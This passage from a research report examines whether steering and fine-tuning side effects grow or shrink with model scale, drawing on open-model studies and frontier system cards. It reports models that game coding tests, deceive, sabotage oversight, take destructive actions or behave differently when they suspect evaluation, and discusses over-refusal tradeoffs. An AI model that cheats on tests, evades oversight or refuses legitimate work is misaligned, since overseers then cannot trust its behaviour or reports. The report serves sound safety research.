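The loss also nearly doubled when the company trained the model to follow instructions, although the penalty stayed in place. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may appear differently in conversations. The loss rose sharply in the final third of the main training too, which the company had not seen in its smaller trial runs. Even a model designed for separation can therefore become more entangled in ways that small tests miss.

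The concept module makes up only 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters, but it is unclear how much it reduces the model's ability. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six other models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. A fair test would compare Steerling-8B with a model trained the same way but without the concept module.

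Knowing a concept's exact direction also didn't prevent steering from having side effects. After the main training, steering expressed the chosen concept more strongly than a prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but text quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). The further training stage, which included practice with steering, raised the scores to 1.25 for expression and 1.06 for quality.

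### Size or ordinary training?

Entanglement is at least partly a product of ordinary training. With the same number of neurons, the sparse story model had much clearer neurons than the ordinary one, and routing can confine a subject to particular parameters when ordinary training would have mixed it with everything else. But the ordinary model predicted text better. Packing features together seems to use a limited model's capacity efficiently, so developers who train for performance alone will probably keep getting models with packed features at any size.

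These experiments provide much less evidence about shared representation. A useful test would repeat the Ducky experiment but route the documents about the character's hostility to friendship to a removable module. If training on the rubber-duck style still made the model hostile to friendships after the module was removed, the link would have leaked into the shared parameters. Running the test at several model sizes, with some documents unlabeled, would show whether such links become easier or harder to contain as models grow.

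All of these models are far smaller than frontier models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 200 times as many parameters as Steerling-8B and 320 times as many as the largest routed model. It has at least ten thousand times as many parameters as the largest interpretable weight-sparse models have nonzero weights. Routing is the most realistic method to use on a frontier model because it adds little overhead, but the developer must decide what to separate before the original training begins.

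## What is known from frontier models

AI companies have steered and retrained their own production models, and the side effects they report look much like those in open models. But none of these reports compares the effects of the same intervention across several models of known size, so they can't show whether entanglement grows or shrinks with scale in frontier models.

### Feature steering in Claude 3 Sonnet

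One of the most detailed tests, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), covers 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose them from the millions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary because they related to social bias or politics. They steered the model with one feature at a time, using factors from −20 to 20, where a negative factor suppresses the feature. They then tested the model's general knowledge, its answers about biomedical research, nine kinds of social bias, and its choices on questions about abortion and immigration.

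Steering factors between −5 and 5 had little effect on general knowledge for all 29 features, and accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for every feature. It may have done so because the damage depends mostly on how far steering moves the activations, regardless of the feature used.

Within the usable range, a side effect could be larger than the effect on the behavior a feature was named for. Raising the factor for "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. A feature for opposing abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percent, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature specifically about immigration changed those answers by only 3.9 percent.

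These results fit shared representation fairly well. Opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together in the text models learn from, so one feature could influence both. But the researchers tested only bias, politics and two kinds of exam question. If steering also changed unrelated behaviors, as crowding predicts, these tests would mostly have missed it.

The labels may also be part of the reason. Anthropic named each feature after the text that activates it, but that text doesn't determine what the feature does when a researcher switches it on. A feature that is active when people discuss gender bias could make the model pay more attention to gender and so give more biased answers.

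Some of the wide effects were useful. Steering toward a single feature, "multiple perspectives and balance," reduced bias in all nine categories, including by 17 percent for age and 7 percent for disability, without lowering accuracy on the bias questions.

Anthropic suggested that a larger dictionary might produce features with fewer off-target effects. Karvonen and colleagues later found that larger dictionaries made concepts harder to isolate in most designs, which gives some reason to doubt this. In a preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that prompts were about as effective and specific as feature steering.

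*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar practical problems from steering refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model. So feature steering has side effects in both a small model and a production model. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the two studies steered different features, so we can't tell which model was more entangled.

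### What OpenAI found after harmful training

OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature is the best evidence that a production model has internal features that control many behaviors at once. But these features have specific effects. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o toward the toxic persona, it recommended more illegal actions but didn't make more factual errors. Steering toward a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. The directions of the ten features that best controlled misalignment were more alike than random pairs, but not identical.

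In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found persona features in four open models as well. Steering with a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and steering the other way returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Any large sample of the web will contain such stories, so persona features probably don't require a frontier model.

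Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. They rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for giving bad advice or writing insecure code, and it became misaligned on other subjects too, even though a score carries far less information than a written example. They suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it. A version of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the standard one, although safety training had made little difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples.

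#### When a model learns to cheat

Cheating on training tasks is a more realistic problem, because a model can learn it without anyone intending to teach it. For example, a model might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, and its misalignment score was zero on their main test. But other tests showed more deception, more invented facts and more sabotage of oversight. The toxic persona feature had also become more active, so measuring it gave a warning sign that the main test missed.

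In 2025, Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat in its own training environments also began to misbehave in other ways. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the other misbehavior. Crowding is unlikely to explain this, since the model was learning much the same skill either way. A more likely explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't strengthen the model's representation of a dishonest character.

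#### What a repair leaves behind

Further training can also remove the broad misalignment while leaving some of the tendency to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, using 35 steps of training on good health advice. Only 0.5 percent of its answers were then misaligned. But at the end of this retraining, it was more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code. The link between insecure code and other misbehavior can therefore change, even in a model that clearly showed it.

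Harmless data can also have side effects. After 5 to 10 steps of training on ordinary human-written examples, GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and mildly misaligned. A small increase in bad behavior after fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the data contained anything malicious.

### Steering newer Claude models

Anthropic has also steered its models against recognizing that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will seem better behaved in tests than it is. Researchers can check for this by suppressing the model's internal representations of that suspicion and seeing whether its behavior changes.

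In Claude Opus 4.6, this moderately increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts and had little effect on other tests, according to the system card (Anthropic's published report on the model's capabilities and safety), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Opus 4.6 had a low rate of misaligned behavior to begin with, as Anthropic notes in the card, so even a small increase could be large in proportion.

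Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse when it classifies a situation as real, in which case ordinary tests underestimate misuse. Or checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognizes suspicious requests, so suppressing that check would also weaken its ability to detect misuse. In the second case, the two processes would share a representation, and the steered model would be a poor guide to how the normal model behaves.

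Interference could also explain the result, if the steering disturbed features for recognizing harm that happen to overlap with those for recognizing tests. Steering with random directions of the same strength would help rule this out, as it did for Ong and colleagues in a 4-billion-parameter model. Mowshowitz also notes that steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but had less effect on awareness it didn't put into words. So the intervention may have been too weak to reveal the full effect.

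#### A link that changed within one model line

Claude's belief that it is being tested seems to influence more of its behavior than it used to. Anthropic has an investigator read each model's internal state during simulated conversations, and a judge then scores whether recognizing a test shaped an important choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), LessWrong user cheema reports that this happened in 43 percent of conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the system card contains little information about whether the belief made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

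An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a programming task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent in Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent in Fable 5.1.

The experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, covers one task and changes the prompt instead of the model's internal state. Still, two versions released about two months apart responded very differently, which a change in training could explain as easily as a change in size.

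#### Emotions and destructive actions

Steering can also change how carefully a model acts. An online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4b*, describes tests in which the model used software tools and could take destructive actions. Steering toward positive emotions increased these actions by about 4 percent, while steering toward negative emotions or rigor reduced them by 5 to 6 percent.

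The same pattern appeared without steering. In the five actions before a destructive one, activity related to positive emotion rose from 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations, and activity related to negative emotion and rigor fell. This makes it less likely that the steering result came only from pushing the model into an unusual state. It also means that a developer who tries to make a model more cheerful could make it slightly more reckless, which tests of tone would not detect.

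When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests or steer the model, without telling the user, to avoid helping develop rival frontier models. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the company reversed this policy within 48 hours, after strong objections, and now openly sends such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Switching models avoids the side effects of steering but gives users a less capable model.

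### Side effects of training a new version

System cards usually compare a new model with earlier versions, but many changes in training separate one version from the next. Some of these comparisons look like entanglement. Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. We would expect this if training against flattery also reduced warmth, which is roughly the reverse of the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

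Helpfulness and caution can conflict in a similar way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests as a coding and computer-use agent, the model helped with legitimate security work most often of the models compared and refused malicious requests least often. The pattern was more mixed for Claude Mythos 5.1, its predecessor in the larger class. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim that it had finished a task.

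Other versions improved on both sides of such a tradeoff. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless actions than Opus 4.7 and refused far fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones.

Suppose a model estimates how suspicious each request is and refuses those above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the model refuse fewer legitimate requests but also help with more malicious ones. It can improve on both only by getting better at telling the two apart. Opus 5.5 looks more like a model whose threshold has moved, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra look more like models that judge requests better.

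More capable models should be better at such judgments, so scale could reduce the harm from entanglement. Helpfulness and caution could still depend on the same estimate of how suspicious a request is, but with a more accurate estimate, the model would make fewer mistakes in either direction. These comparisons can't confirm that size is the cause, because the companies changed much else between versions.

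### Why the reports don't add up to a trend

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, which is the most basic obstacle to studying the effect of scale. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a news article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Product names give a rough order of size at best. Sonnet 5 scored lower on alignment than recent models in the Opus and Mythos classes, which are more capable, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much larger they are or how their training differed.

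Training methods also change with almost every release. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to improvements ranging from the composition of its original training data to the grading of its answers in reinforcement learning. If steering or fine-tuning GPT-6 Astra causes fewer side effects than it does in GPT-5.6 Sol, any of these changes could be responsible.

The tests also change. OpenAI warns in the same system card that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because it keeps revising its policies, graders and datasets. It revised some of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests within three weeks of the model's release. A plot of scores from five system cards against release dates would therefore partly show changes in measurement.

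Most reports on internal interventions also cover one model at a time. Anthropic tested political features in Claude 3 Sonnet, test awareness in Opus 4.6 and emotions in Mythos Preview. The experiments differed in their targets, side effects and steering strengths. To compare model sizes, a company would have to repeat one experiment on several models.

Finally, companies choose what to publish. They may leave out steering experiments that failed, training runs they abandoned because of side effects, or results that would help competitors. We don't know which way this biases the published evidence. A company could prefer reassuring results, but a striking side effect makes a more interesting paper than a steering vector that did nothing.

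### How far the public size studies reach

Nearly all the evidence about size comes from open models. The table shows the combined range of model sizes that public studies have covered for each kind of intervention, and compares the largest model in each range with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which makes it a convenient stand-in for frontier models of unknown size. The row on lost abilities excludes experiments on models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

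| Intervention and what researchers measured | Sizes compared | V4-Pro is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: intended effect | 160 million to 72 billion | 22 |
| Steering: side effects | 1.5 to 12 billion | 130 |
| Weight edits: general ability | 160 million to 72 billion | 22 |
| Weight edits: unrelated facts | 355 million to 6 billion | 270 |
| Fine-tuning: lost abilities | 0.5 to 80 billion | 20 |
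| Narrow harmful fine-tuning: spread | 0.5 to 671 billion | 2.4 |
| Merging separately trained models | 0.5 to 72 billion | 22 |
| Routing knowledge to removable parts | 8 million to 5 billion | 320 |

Most of these ranges combine several studies with different methods, so the evidence is thinner than the ranges suggest. The size gap between the models studied and frontier models is largest for the measurements most relevant here, those of steering's side effects. Studies of these effects, such as SteeringSafety, together cover models from 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, a range of three doublings, and V4-Pro is another seven doublings larger.

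The evidence on narrow fine-tuning comes closest to frontier models, so the size trend that Schreiber and Goldstein reported is the most directly relevant to them, despite its weaknesses.

The frontier may be much closer in width. Each layer of V4-Pro reads a vector twice as long as in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. By the 1/√*m* rule, doubling the width reduces a typical overlap between unrelated features by only about 30 percent. The reduction is about 65 percent if V4-Pro's extra vectors between layers count fully as width.

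Extrapolation is riskier for shared representation, since no formula connects it to width or parameter count. A larger model could also start doing something that smaller models hardly do, as may have happened with endogenous steering resistance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

Companies could fill much of this gap without revealing how large their models are. Those that train a series of smaller trial models before a large one could apply the same steering method or fine-tuning dataset to each, then publish the side effects measured when the intended effect is equally strong in every model. They would only need to give each model's size as a fraction of the largest.
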